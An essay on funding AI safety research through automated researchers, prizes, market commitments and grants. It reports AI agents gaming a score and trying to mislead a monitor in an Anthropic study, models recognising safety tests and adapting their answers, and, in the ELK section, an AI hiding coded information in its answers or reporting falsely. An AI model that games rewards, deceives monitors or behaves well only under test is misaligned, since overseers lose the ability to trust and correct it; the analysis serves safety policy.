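If AI systems could do some of the research, a funder could buy more of it without bidding up scientists' pay. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI can do such work, using agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 at Anthropic. They asked the agents to reduce ten known faults in small open models, including deception, agreeing with users' mistakes, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

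Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read a survey of earlier research, proposed a way to retrain the model, and wrote a short paper explaining it. If a separate AI monitor approved the code, they trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and shared the score with the other agents. The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and perfect behavior the method closed on three to five tests, and it was zero unless the model improved on every test. Methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions didn't count.

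The agents improved the models on all ten faults and, according to Anthropic, closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. Their best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The best automated method beat the best human proposal every time, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat it. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't help.

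The contest somewhat favored the agents, which could try about 150 methods for each fault and learn from the scores, while the people had to submit an idea without testing it. The highest of 150 noisy scores also tends to be partly luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and suggest that people could refine the methods the agents find.

An agent still costs much less, at about $4 an hour compared with the $150 an hour that the human researchers received. Five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, less than one person's eight-hour day at the human rate. But the $4 excludes the chips, and training 150 models for half an hour each would add roughly $900 at the hourly price used above, before any testing. The figures also exclude the pay of the researchers who chose the faults, checked the tests and built the system. Automation therefore moves much of the cost from salaries to compute,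 which is also scarce.

A second experiment was closer to real use. A weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, had about 60 hours to create training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet 5 was working to improve the score on that same kind of audit, while the released model's training had to address many other problems.

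The monitors found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most cases, the agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. In others, it imitated the format of the tests or tried to mislead the monitor about a forbidden plan. None of these attempts became a reported result. The monitors used the same model as the agents, though, and caught the cheating partly by reading the agents' reasoning, which Anthropic warns may not work with future models.

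The study covers only faults that people already know how to measure. It didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training, and the methods may have damaged abilities that nobody checked. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research can be dangerous when people can't reliably judge the results, because mistakes may go unnoticed. People can't reliably judge whether a much more capable AI is hiding its intentions, and using more agents won't help if nobody can tell which answer is right.

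Automated researchers therefore loosen the limit on money mainly for well-defined tasks. A funder could use them to improve a known safeguard while paying people to discover new dangers, design tests and check surprising results. The agents would also still benefit from publicly funded research. On one fault, 98% of their methods used the same published technique, and removing the survey of earlier research lowered their score from 29.4% to 20.7%, though in a single comparison.

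## Paying for results when success is hard to verify

Pull funding pays only for results, so it looks attractive to a government that can't tell which approach to AI safety will succeed. But it requires someone to recognize success, and in much of AI safety nobody can do that reliably yet.

A prize goes to whoever meets a published target. An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a future product, or to top up its price, once it meets a set standard. Retroactive funding rewards work that has already proved useful, often without a target announced beforehand.

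### Why economists favor paying for results

OscarD (2026) argues in *AI safety prizes* that prizes work well when the funder knows the goal but not how to reach it or who is best placed to try. Suppose a government offers $3m for a method that would cost $1m to develop. A team will enter only if it thinks its chance of winning is better than one in three, so teams with weak ideas stay out without an official having to judge them. A grant program would have to judge ideas from written proposals, whose authors all claim to be confident.

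*The Economics of Invention Incentives* (Wright, 1983), the classic analysis, compares patents, prizes and research contracts, and finds that the best choice depends on what researchers know that the government doesn't. If the government knows as much as the researchers, it can hire the right number of them. If researchers know more about their own chances of success, a prize makes use of that knowledge. Patents do better when researchers also know more about what the invention will be worth, because a patent on a more valuable invention earns more, while the government has to fix the size of a prize in advance.

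Patents don't help much with catastrophic risk because most of the people a safety method protects will never buy it, which leaves prizes and contracts. A disadvantage of prizes is that several teams may spend money on the same idea when only one can win. Maurer and Scotchmer therefore argue that no funding method is best in general, and that economists can compare methods only for a particular kind of research.

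In 1998, the economist Michael Kremer proposed using auctions to set the size of the reward, an idea that *Prizes vs Patents* counts among the main ones in this field. Companies bid for a patent, and the government usually pays the inventor somewhat more than the bids suggest the patent is worth, then makes the invention free for everyone. Occasionally it lets the highest bidder buy the patent instead, so that companies have a reason to bid honestly. An auction would badly undervalue most safety research, because companies would bid only what they could earn from it.

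*Prizes vs Patents* concludes that public rewards work best for inventions that are easy to define and very valuable to society. AI safety research may well be very valuable, but it is often hard to define.

### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

The best-known test of pull funding was for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2007, when pneumococcus was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries, five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5bn to help pay for a vaccine. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reviews what happened.

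The commitment was meant to solve a bargaining problem that economists call the hold-up problem. Suppose a factory costs $300m to build and each dose then costs $1 to make. Once the factory exists, its owner would rather sell at $1.50 than not sell, so buyers can push the price too low to repay the $300m. A company that expects this will build a small factory or none. A binding promise made before construction helps to solve this problem.

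In *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (2020), Kremer and colleagues model the hold-up problem formally. If donors only add a fixed amount to the price of each dose, a company without competitors can build a small factory and still collect the whole fund, just more slowly. They propose tying the money to the capacity a company commits to.

The pneumococcal program did this. Companies competed for ten-year contracts at no more than $3.50 a dose. A company that promised to supply a certain share of the expected need of 200 million doses a year received the same share of the $1.5bn as an extra payment on its first sales. GSK and Pfizer each began by promising 30 million doses a year, or 15% of the need, which entitled each to $225m.

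By 2018, nearly half of the children in the 73 eligible countries were getting the vaccine, a higher share than in the rest of the world. The Serum Institute of India qualified with a third vaccine in 2019. Kremer and colleagues estimate that vaccination had saved 700,000 lives by 2020.

Kremer and colleagues attribute this effect to the vaccine, not to the commitment. A vaccine against the strains common in rich countries already existed in 2007, and versions for developing countries were in late-stage trials, so some children would have been vaccinated without the commitment. To estimate the commitment's own effect, they compare the program with the rotavirus vaccine, which the same international body bought over a similar period without a commitment. Coverage in the eligible countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus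 vaccine. At the rotavirus pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine.

That is suggestive, but it rests on comparing two vaccines that could have spread at different speeds for other reasons. The three economists had also helped design the program. *Unjournal Evals*, which summarizes outside assessments of their paper, calls further checks on the estimates an obvious next step.

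Activists also objected that the $3.50 price was more than the vaccine cost to make. Both companies kept supplying it when the price later fell to $2.90, and Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one of them would probably have joined for less. But they argue that offering too little is a much worse mistake than offering too much, because children die if the companies refuse. Under their assumptions, $3.50 was a better offer than $2 even if offering $2 carried only a 4% risk of refusal.

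For AI safety, the program is better evidence about how to spread a known method than about how to discover one. Suppose a government wants developers to adopt a proven defense against model theft. It could set aside $300m and pay each developer in proportion to the share of the leading developers' compute it promises to protect, so a developer covering a tenth would receive $30m. Auditors could check whether the defense was in place. But partial adoption would achieve less than partial vaccination, which still saves many lives, because thieves could steal models from the unprotected developers. The government would therefore want to hold back part of the money until all the leading developers had joined.

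### Why alignment is harder to buy

A vaccine can be tested by comparing how many vaccinated and unvaccinated people fall ill, but there is no agreed test for alignment. Researchers can measure whether a model complies with disguised harmful requests, but not whether a system more capable than they are would pursue its own aims if it got the chance. Any published test would be only a proxy for that, and researchers competing for the money would work to pass the test.

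Some systems may behave well only when they are being tested. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*, a news feed, relays a report by The Decoder that OpenAI finds its newer models increasingly able to detect safety tests and adapt their answers. If a prize rewards good behavior under test, the funder could end up paying for a method that makes a model better at recognizing tests, which would make dangerous behavior harder to detect.

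Failures can also appear after the government has paid the prize. A vaccine that protects children in a trial will usually protect similar children elsewhere, but a safety method that works on this year's models may fail on next year's, which can do things nobody could test before. The government could try to recover the prize, but that would help little after a catastrophe.

### How false passes add up

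Suppose 100 teams enter a contest and 10 of them have real solutions, which always pass the test. If 20% of the other 90 entries also pass, there are 28 winners, and 36% of them have real solutions. If a second check reduces false passes to 4%, an average of 3.6 of the 90 pass, and 74% of the winners have real solutions.

In general, if a fraction *p* of the entries are real and a fraction *q* of the rest pass, the share of winners that are real is

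*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) · *q*)

| Real solutions among the entries | Real winners if 20% of the rest pass | Real winners if 4% of the rest pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 10% | 36% | 74% |
| 30% | 68% | 91% |

The top row is the most worrying for alignment, because real solutions may well be that rare. Even with the second check, four out of five winners would be false.

If each winner gets $1m, the government pays $28m for 10 real solutions with one check and $13.6m with two. The second check saves $14.4m and covers only the 28 entries that passed the first, so it is worth doing if it costs less than about $500,000 per entry. Most contests spend far less than that on judging.

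The second check works this well only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose half of the false passes, 9 entries, come from models that can recognize any test. Those entries will pass the second check too. If a fifth of the other 9 false passes also get through, the contest has about 21 winners, and only 48% of them are real. Running a similar test twice can therefore lead to overconfidence in the results.

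A bigger prize can make the problem worse by attracting weak entries. If another 100 teams enter and none has a real solution, the first check alone would produce 48 winners, 21% of them with real solutions. A prize discourages weak entries only when attempts are expensive, as in the $1m example above, and AI systems are making them cheap. Anthropic's automated researchers tried about 150 methods for each fault they worked on, and someone could enter all 150 in a contest.

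In the two-developer example, suppose the government spends $10bn on prizes, and each dollar paid for a real solution reduces risk as much as a dollar of ordinary research. If 36% of the winning solutions are real, the prizes are worth $3.6bn of research. The developers would have spent $4.5bn without the prizes, so they cut their own spending by $3.6bn, and the catastrophe probability stays at 9.0%. If 74% are real, the prizes are worth $7.4bn and the probability falls to 8.5%. This assumes that developers can tell which solutions are real. If they can't, they may rely on false ones, and the prizes could increase the risk of catastrophe.

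### What past safety prizes bought

AI safety has had several prizes, all small. The AI Alignment Prize ran for four rounds, and entries fell from 40 in the first to 10 in the last, according to *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*. The organizers blamed a lack of prestige and the time judging took. The table compares this prize with four later efforts.

| Prize | Entries | Awards | Money paid |
|---|---|---|---|
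| AI Alignment Prize, 2017–2019 | 99 | 17 | About $50,000 |
| Eliciting Latent Knowledge, 2022 | 197 | 32 prizes, 24 honorable mentions | $274,000 |
| Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022 | 99 | 11 | $55,000 |
| SafeBench, 2024–2025 | Nearly 100 | 8 | $250,000 |
| Corrigibility prizes, 2026 | Existing work only | About two dozen researchers | $75,000 |

The five together paid about $700,000. By comparison, XPRIZE (2026) has named the winners of an $11m competition for detecting and fighting wildfires, where success is much easier to recognize.

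The Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK) contest addressed one of the hardest problems in alignment. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, wanted a way to train an AI to report honestly what it knows, even when people can't check. For example, a thief might take a diamond that an AI is guarding and trick the camera. The AI can tell, but if its training has taught it to give the answer that a person watching the video would believe, it will report that the diamond is safe.

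Nobody could test a solution directly, so the organizers judged proposals by argument. Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 for any training strategy that survived all the counterexamples published so far, and up to $50,000 for an especially promising new idea. A proposal could therefore win by forcing the organizers to think of a new counterexample, even if it didn't solve the problem. The center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that eight people shared $70,000 for the best of 30 proposals in an early round.

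The organizers found objections to the winning proposals as well. One popular strategy was to reward an AI's answers when they helped a second AI with some task, on the theory that true answers are the most useful. But the first AI could pass coded information through the phrasing of its answers, or through its answers to questions nobody can check, such as those about events on the far side of the moon. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* presents objections like this one to each main family of proposals. It also reports "fuzzy judgment calls" and slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest.

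No proposal won more than $20,000, and most explored approaches that the organizers had already considered. The contest failed to buy a solution, but it did rather well at getting people to work on the problem, which was one of its stated purposes. The average cost was about $1,400 per proposal.

The Inverse Scaling Prize had the more measurable goal of finding tasks on which language models do worse as they get larger. In one winning task, the model has to finish a famous saying with the wrong word. Larger models are more likely to finish it the usual way, apparently because they have memorized it better. According to *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023), entrants could test their tasks on OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The organizers then tried the tasks on unreleased models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so a task that exploited the quirks of one company's models would fail.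 The organizers also paid people to check a sample of each winning task's answers.

The organizers of the Inverse Scaling Prize had planned to give up to $250,000 in prizes, including a grand prize of $100,000, but gave only 11 third prizes of $5,000 each. *Inverse Scaling Prize Second Round Winners* explains that they found no robust, major problems that would matter in the long term. Refusing to pay for weak results was a strength of the contest, but the judges may have missed flaws in the entries they did reward. A reader pointed out that the right answer in one winning logic task always seemed to be "yes", so a model could get a perfect score by giving that answer every time.

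Several of the winning trends later reversed when researchers tried the tasks on larger models, and performance that had been getting worse began to improve. The original results were correct for the models tested but didn't predict how the next generation would perform. A safety method could likewise work on current models and fail on later ones, with more serious consequences.

SafeBench was a competition that paid for ways of measuring AI risk rather than reducing it. The Center for AI Safety ran it with money from Schmidt Sciences and gave entrants eleven months to submit a benchmark, according to *USD250k in Prizes SafeBench Competition Announcement*. A panel of judges chose eight winners, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*. One was AgentDojo, which tests whether AI agents can do useful work while under attack. Invariant Labs'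 *AgentDojo wins competition* notes that AgentDojo's creators had released it and presented it at a leading conference before it won $50,000. They might have built it without the prize, though the prize may have encouraged them to finish it.

Max Harms runs a small fund for research on corrigibility, meaning an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. In 2026 he gave retroactive awards of $27,000 in July and $48,000 in September, including $14,000 for a single paper. In *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (Harms, 2026), he admits that the awards are more ad hoc than he would like and reflect only his own judgment. Nobody expected them, so they can't have motivated the work they rewarded. He hopes that larger, regular and predictable prizes will persuade researchers to aim for them.

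### Making a weak test harder to fool

The simplest solution is to replace unusable targets like "align a superhuman AI" with narrower ones. For example, a contest could reward a method that removes hidden backdoors from models the entrants haven't seen, without making the models less capable. The judges could plant the backdoors themselves, so they would know the right answer. For secure software, an even better option is to require a mathematical proof that a computer can check.

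Narrow targets invite lobbying. Kremer and colleagues observe that companies with a product close to market lobby hardest, for targets they can soon reach and for specifications that exclude their rivals. AI developers would presumably lobby for tests that their own models already pass. A government should have people without a commercial interest write the test, and should expect research that meets a narrow target to solve only the specific problem it addresses.

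Hidden tests stop entrants from preparing for particular questions. The organizers of the K Prize, a contest for AI systems that write code, began collecting the test only after 616 teams had submitted their entries, so no model could have seen the answers (Konwinski 2025, *K Prize round one closed; what's next*). The first open-source system to score 90% wins $1m. Organizers also need to limit how often each team can try, because with enough attempts some entries will do well by luck. In the 2025 competition run by ARC Prize, which tests reasoning and not safety, teams made about ten entries each. A hidden test still doesn't help against a model that can tell when it is being tested.

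Paying people to break solutions is more promising, because a successful attack is usually much easier to verify than a claim of safety. In the example with 100 entries, 18 false solutions pass the first test. If attackers find the flaws in four fifths of them, 3.6 remain and 74% of the winners are real, the same share as with the second check. Unlike a fixed test, attackers can also adapt to each solution.

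The UK's AI Security Institute has already paid for attacks in this way, in a contest with the security company Gray Swan to break the safeguards of AI agents. The top ten contestants shared about $54,000, and six of them had each found more than 900 breaks. In Amazon's 2025 tournament for AI systems that write code, some teams built automated attackers and others built defenses, and defenders lost points for blocking harmless requests. Every team received $250,000 in sponsorship plus cloud credits, and the winners received more (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The sponsorship was push funding, which let university teams compete without risking their own money.

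Rewarding attackers tempts people to cheat. Somebody could enter a solution with a deliberate flaw and share the reward with a friend who "discovers" it. A refundable deposit larger than the reward would make this unprofitable. It would also discourage people from entering hundreds of machine-written proposals, though the organizers would have to waive it for researchers who couldn't afford it.

A government can also delay part of the payment in case a flaw appears later. Suppose a team wins $1m, but receives only $300,000 immediately and the rest after three years if nobody has broken its method. If the team values money 10% less for each year it has to wait, the prize is worth about $810,000 to it today, so the government would have to offer roughly $1.2m to provide the same incentive as $1m paid immediately. A small team may be unable to wait at all. The team also has to trust a future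 government to pay, which is easier if an independent trustee holds the money from the start. And three years is long enough only if models as capable as the ones people worry about exist by then.

When no test exists, a funder has to rely on expert judgment. Experts can recognize an important idea that no published target would have covered, but they disagree, have favorites and take a long time. They may soon have far more to read. Researchers published under 4 million papers in 2000 and over 10 million in 2024, and the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* warns that AI-written research could make evaluation, rather than production, the limit on the growth of knowledge. A safety prize should therefore budget as carefully for judging as for the awards, have at least two judges score each entry separately, and publish how often they disagree.

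### Rewarding the inventor with a contract

A funder can also make the reward depend on what happens when people use the invention. *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation* (Che, Iossa and Rey, 2017) considers a buyer who wants someone to invent something and then someone to build it. The buyer can't see how hard the inventor works and doesn't know how much it would cost each company to build the invention. Hiring the cheapest builder is efficient but doesn't reward the inventor.

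They propose giving the inventor an advantage in the competition for the building contract if the invention is valuable enough, and a disadvantage if it isn't. The prospect of a profitable contract then encourages inventors to look for valuable ideas. In the published version of the paper, Che and colleagues find that the inventor should receive cash only in addition to the contract, and only when the invention is especially valuable. To encourage research, this approach favors a valuable invention's creator even over a somewhat cheaper builder.

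For example, a team that invents a way to monitor AI agents could get the first chance at a five-year contract to run it for public agencies. The government would pay each year and could stop if the monitor began missing problems. The government would learn more from five years of use than from a one-week test, and the inventor would have a reason to keep improving the method as models changed.

Verification is still a problem under this model because the buyer has to judge how valuable the invention is before deciding whom to favor. Contracts also work only for things that someone can build and operate, so they couldn't reward a proof that a popular approach to alignment can't work, even though such a proof might be very valuable.

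### Which research to buy by results

The choice between pull and push funding depends mostly on whether an outsider can check the result within a few years.

| Research problem | Can an outsider check the result? | Suitable funding |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking an existing safeguard | Yes, by repeating the attack | Pull: a reward for each new kind of break |
| Proving that critical software is secure | Yes, with a computer, if the specification is right | Pull: a prize or a contract with payment on delivery |
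| Reducing a known fault in current models | Mostly, with hidden tests and attackers | Pull, with part of the payment delayed |
| Getting a proven safeguard into use | Yes, with audits | Pull: an advance commitment tied to coverage |
| Designing a new safety test | Partly, once others have used it | Push to develop it, then a retroactive prize |
| Detecting whether a capable model hides its intentions | Not yet | Push |
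| Discovering dangers nobody has thought of | Only afterwards | Push, with occasional retroactive prizes |

The problems at the bottom of the table include those most closely connected to catastrophe, so pull funding can't replace grants. Similarly, Kremer and colleagues intend advance commitments to supplement direct funding of vaccine research. Even the Serum Institute's vaccine received substantial push funding.

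A problem can move up the table as tests improve. If researchers learned to build models that hid their intentions in a known way, a contest could ask entrants to identify those models among ordinary ones. Push funding for these test models would make later prizes possible. Winning the contest would show only that a method can catch deception that people planted, so the government should keep paying other researchers to look for deception that arises by itself.

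## Checking that the money adds safety research

A government can pay for safety research and end up with little more of it than before. Its grant may replace money somebody else would have spent, which economists call crowding out. A company may qualify for a subsidy by renaming work it was already doing. Even new research may make AI more powerful as well as safer, and the added danger then cancels some of the benefit.

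These problems have different signs. With crowding out, the recipients' own spending falls, or grows more slowly than the government forecast. With relabeling, another line in a company's accounts shrinks as its safety line grows. When safety research spills over into capabilities, the models also do better on tests of general ability.

### How a grant can leave the total unchanged

Suppose two donors each give $5m to a safety institute. The government then taxes each donor $2m and gives the institute the $4m. If both donors cut their gifts to $3m, the institute still receives $10m and each donor is still $5m poorer. They chose that outcome before the tax, so they have no reason to choose a different one now.

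The economist Peter Warr established this neutrality result in the early 1980s, and Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, made it more general. In their model, a donor cares about the total supply of the public good and about what it has left for itself. Its choice therefore depends on

*w* + *G*ₒ

where *w* is the donor's own wealth and *G*ₒ is what everyone else contributes. Suppose the government takes *t* from each of *n* donors, and every donor gives *t* less. A donor's wealth falls by *t*. The other donors give (*n* − 1)*t* less, but the government gives *nt*, so *G*ₒ rises by *t*. The sum is the same as before, and so is the total the donor wants.

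This holds only if the tax falls solely on people who already contribute and is not so large that some of them stop (Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, 2020, *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*). If the government took $6m from each of the two donors, they could cut their gifts by only $5m each, and the institute would end up with $12m.

Most taxpayers fund no safety research, so a real grant doesn't meet the first condition. In the standard model, donors then cut their giving by less than the grant, because taxpayers' money leaves them better off and they spend part of the gain on the public good. But the companies in the two-developer example cut back dollar for dollar even when taxpayers pay. Each stops funding research once another billion dollars would protect less than a billion of its own money, and getting richer doesn't change that comparison.

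| Policy | Public cost | Developers' own spending | Total research | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $4.5bn | $4.5bn | 9.0% |
| $4bn grant | $4bn | $0.5bn | $4.5bn | 9.0% |
| $10bn grant | $10bn | $0 | $10bn | 8.0% |
| $10bn grant, if developers didn't cut back | $10bn | $4.5bn | $14.5bn | 7.4% |
| 50% match | $9.2bn | $9.2bn | $18.3bn | 7.0% |

The $4bn grant adds no safety research because it only replaces money the developers would have spent themselves. The first $4.5bn of the $10bn grant also replaces their spending, and only the remaining $5.5bn adds research, so the risk falls to 8.0% instead of 7.4%.

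Matching gets the government far more research than a grant of the same size because it lowers the price a developer pays for the next experiment. A developer that pays half the cost keeps funding research until another $1bn of it protects only $500m of the developer's own money. As a result, developers' own spending doubles.

The $18.3bn is also what the two developers would choose if they acted together. Faias and colleagues describe Varian's result that two contributors can both gain by subsidizing each other. If each developer agreed to pay half of the other's safety bill, they would reach $18.3bn without public money, but they would have to trust each other's bills.

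### What donors do in practice

Real donors rarely cut back by the full amount. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, explains this by assuming that people also give for private reasons, such as guilt, social pressure or the "warm glow" of helping. Paying a tax doesn't provide a warm glow, so people still give some money voluntarily.

*An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis* (Andreoni, 1993) tested the theory on 108 economics students. They played in groups of three, and each had seven tokens to keep or put into a shared fund. Under the game's payoffs, self-interested players would each contribute three tokens, although the group would do best if everyone contributed six. In the taxed version, two of each player's tokens went into the fund automatically, so self-interested players would add only one more.

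Counting the tax, taxed players contributed an average of 0.57 tokens more, so they offset 71.5% of the tax. In the final round with each set of partners, they offset 84%. If crowding out had been complete, the average contribution would not have changed. Andreoni had removed any charitable cause from the game to make complete crowding out as likely as possible. He also cites earlier studies of real donations that estimated crowding out at only 5% to 28%.

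Philanthropists who fund AI safety probably resemble the donors in those studies. Companies get private benefits from their own research, such as a better reputation and staff who understand the methods, rather than a warm glow. If crowding out were between 5% and 28%, the $10bn grant would lower the risk to between 7.5% and 7.8%. At the laboratory rate of 71.5%, the developers would stop spending altogether, and the risk would be 8.0%. Nobody seems to have measured the crowding-out rate for AI safety.

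Crowding out is harder to predict when contributors don't know each other's incomes. Barbieri and Malueg find that it can then be less than, equal to or more than one for one, and in the last case a grant reduces total contributions. AI developers also know little about each other's safety budgets, so a government shouldn't rule out that a grant will reduce total spending on safety research.

### Renaming ordinary work

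Relabeling is easier to study, because tax returns sometimes show where the money came from. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) examined a program that cuts a company's income tax rate to 15% if its research spending exceeds a certain share of its sales. Since 2008 the ordinary tax rate has been 25%, and the threshold has been 6% of sales for small companies, 4% for medium ones and 3% for large ones.

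Such a threshold strongly tempts companies to overstate their research spending. Suppose a large company has sales of 1bn yuan, taxable profits of 100m and research spending of 25m. If it reports another 5m of research, it reaches 3% of sales and saves 10m in tax. The cheapest way to do this is to relabel 5m of office expenses as research.

Chen and colleagues used tax records for about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011. Reported research spending clustered just above the threshold for each size of company. They estimate that in 2011 the program raised reported research by 10% among small companies near the threshold, 17% among medium ones and 25% among large ones.

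Chinese accounting rules put research under administrative expenses, along with items such as travel and office equipment. When Chen and colleagues plotted these other expenses against research spending, they found a sudden drop at each threshold. For large companies the drop was 0.8% of sales, or about a quarter of the research spending they needed to qualify. Companies showed no such drop at the thresholds for other size groups, and there was no sign that they were manipulating their sales figures.

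Chen and colleagues modeled how companies respond to the program and estimate that 24.2% of the reported research was other spending relabeled as research. The figure isn't exact, because some companies may instead have moved money from administration to research or started counting research they had previously overlooked. The program also produced a good deal of genuine research.

If the same share of claims under the 20% safety credit described earlier were for relabeled work, the two developers would do $8.9bn of safety research but report $11.8bn. The credit would cost $2.4bn instead of $1.8bn, and the catastrophe probability would still be 8.2%.

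AI developers could probably relabel more spending than Chinese manufacturers did. Trout points out that safety investments are hard to separate from improvements in product quality. A company whose chatbot stopped inventing facts would gain a large advantage over competitors, so developers are surely working on that problem already. Under a loosely written credit, they could claim all of that work as safety research.

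Chen and colleagues find that a threshold can still be more cost-effective than an ordinary credit when relabeling is common, because fewer companies qualify and auditors can examine each one more closely. This argument is weaker for AI, because there are so few leading developers that auditors could examine them all under either system. A threshold would also be easy to meet by relabeling existing work instead of doing more safety research. A developer that spent 6% of its research compute on safety and another 10% on mixed work could reach a 10% threshold by reclassifying less than half of the mixed work as safety research.

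### The dispute over human feedback

Even genuine safety research can make AI more powerful. The best-known dispute concerns RLHF, which trains a model to give answers people prefer. When OpenAI used it to create InstructGPT in 2022, people preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Critics see this as evidence that money spent on safety helped create a commercial product and speed up the AI race.

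*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) collects arguments for and against counting training on human preferences as safety research. One argument against is that people prefer clever assistants, so training a model to please them also makes it more capable. Another is that many of the preferences concern business tasks, such as summarizing documents or completing code, and have little to do with human values more broadly.

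On the other side, what a system can do is different from whether people can direct it. A very capable system might follow its instructions exactly and still do something its users would hate. Its skills might also carry over to new situations while its good behavior did not. Defenders of RLHF can add that developers would probably have found such a simple method soon anyway, and that researchers needed it as a basis for better ones. This argument is hard to settle because nobody can observe how AI would have developed without RLHF.

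RLHF may also fail to solve the most important problem, which is making much more capable systems safe. Trout notes that many experts doubt gradual refinements of existing methods will be enough. A funder can accept that the early experiments were worthwhile and still decline to pay for the next small improvement.

### Tests that mostly measure capability

Ren and colleagues think intuition is a poor guide to which research improves safety in particular, so they measured how closely results on safety tests follow general capability. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on a range of capability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics and common sense, into a single capability score for each model. This score captured about 71% of the variation between models. They then checked whether each safety test ranked the models in the same order as the capability score did. A correlation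 of 100% means the same order, 0% means no relation, and −100% means the reverse order.

| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 78.7% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| GPQA | Answers to graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 33.2% |
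| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behavior in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

By comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. The first four safety tests in the table therefore gave researchers little information beyond what an ordinary capability test would. The table includes GPQA because researchers use it to study how people could supervise systems that know more than they do.

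A developer can train a larger model, get a higher score on one of these tests and present the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing". As an example, they cite Google DeepMind, which reported results on one part of a bias test. Scores on that part closely follow capability, and the test's creators had included it only for comparison.

The choice of measure can matter more than the research topic. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with the models' accuracy, because it also rewards correct answers. Another, which measures only the gap between confidence and accuracy, had a correlation of 20.1%. A funder that rewarded better Brier scores would mostly pay for more accurate models.

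The correlation between safety scores and capability is a rough sign of what would happen without a subsidy. Where scores rise with capability, developers will raise them anyway, so public money adds little. The case for a subsidy is stronger where scores fall as models become more capable, as they did for resisting the user's opinion.

A low correlation doesn't make a test good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, and a safety method can still be useful when the correlation is high. The study's models are also far weaker than today's, so the correlations may have changed. Several results from the Inverse Scaling Prize reversed when researchers tried larger models.

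A fairer way to judge a method is to train the same model with and without it, then compare the two on safety and capability tests. Suppose earlier models gained 3 points on a safety test for every point of capability. If the method raises the safety score by 10 points and capability by 2, the extra capability would normally account for about 6 of the 10 points. The other 4 are a better measure of the safety gain the funder paid for.

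A safety method may reduce risk by less than you would expect from its test scores, even if it does nothing to make AI more capable. This is because in Gan's racing model, developers race faster when safety research becomes more productive.

### Why useful methods spread

A good reply to critics of research with commercial uses is that developers adopt useful methods without being forced to. RLHF spread throughout the industry because it made products better. Developers may never deploy a safeguard that makes a model slower or less helpful.

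Suppose a method removes 20% of the risk from any developer that uses it but makes products worse, so only one developer in four adopts it. Average risk falls by 5%. A second method removes only 10% but improves products, so every developer adopts it and average risk falls by 10%, if the method has no other effect on the danger. If the extra capability raised the underlying danger by about 5.6%, the two methods would reduce risk equally. If it raised the danger by about 11%, the second method would have no net benefit.

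This reply supports doing such research more than subsidizing it, because developers will usually pay for a method that helps sell their products. Public money is more likely to add research when it funds early work, before anyone knows whether a method will be useful, or work to make an expensive safeguard cheap enough for developers to accept.

### Checks a funder can use

A funder can limit crowding out by making its money conditional on a baseline. In the two-developer example, it could offer the $10bn grant only if the developers kept up their own $4.5bn of research. The risk would then fall to 7.4%. If they split the cost equally, each would pay $2.2bn for research that lowered its expected loss by $3.0bn, so both might accept. When safety spending is growing quickly, the baseline should rise each year with forecast spending. Otherwise a developer could meet the condition while cancelling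 increases it had already planned.

The Chinese study also shows why a funder needs to see more than the safety research budget. Chen and colleagues could detect relabeling because research and other administrative expenses appeared in the same records. A funder could make the same check if an AI developer reported safety research and product safety on separate lines. If reported spending on safety research rises by $500m in the same year that reported spending on product safety falls by $450m, the funder should ask to see the new experiments.

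Requiring recipients to publish also helps, because outside researchers can judge whether a paper contains anything new, and a company that has merely renamed its product filters will have little to publish. Recipients should have to report results on both safety and capability tests, as well as failed experiments, so that others don't repeat them. Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who creates a safety test report how closely scores on it correlate with capability. Some findings would help attackers or careless developers, so the funder should let recipients share those only with a reviewer.

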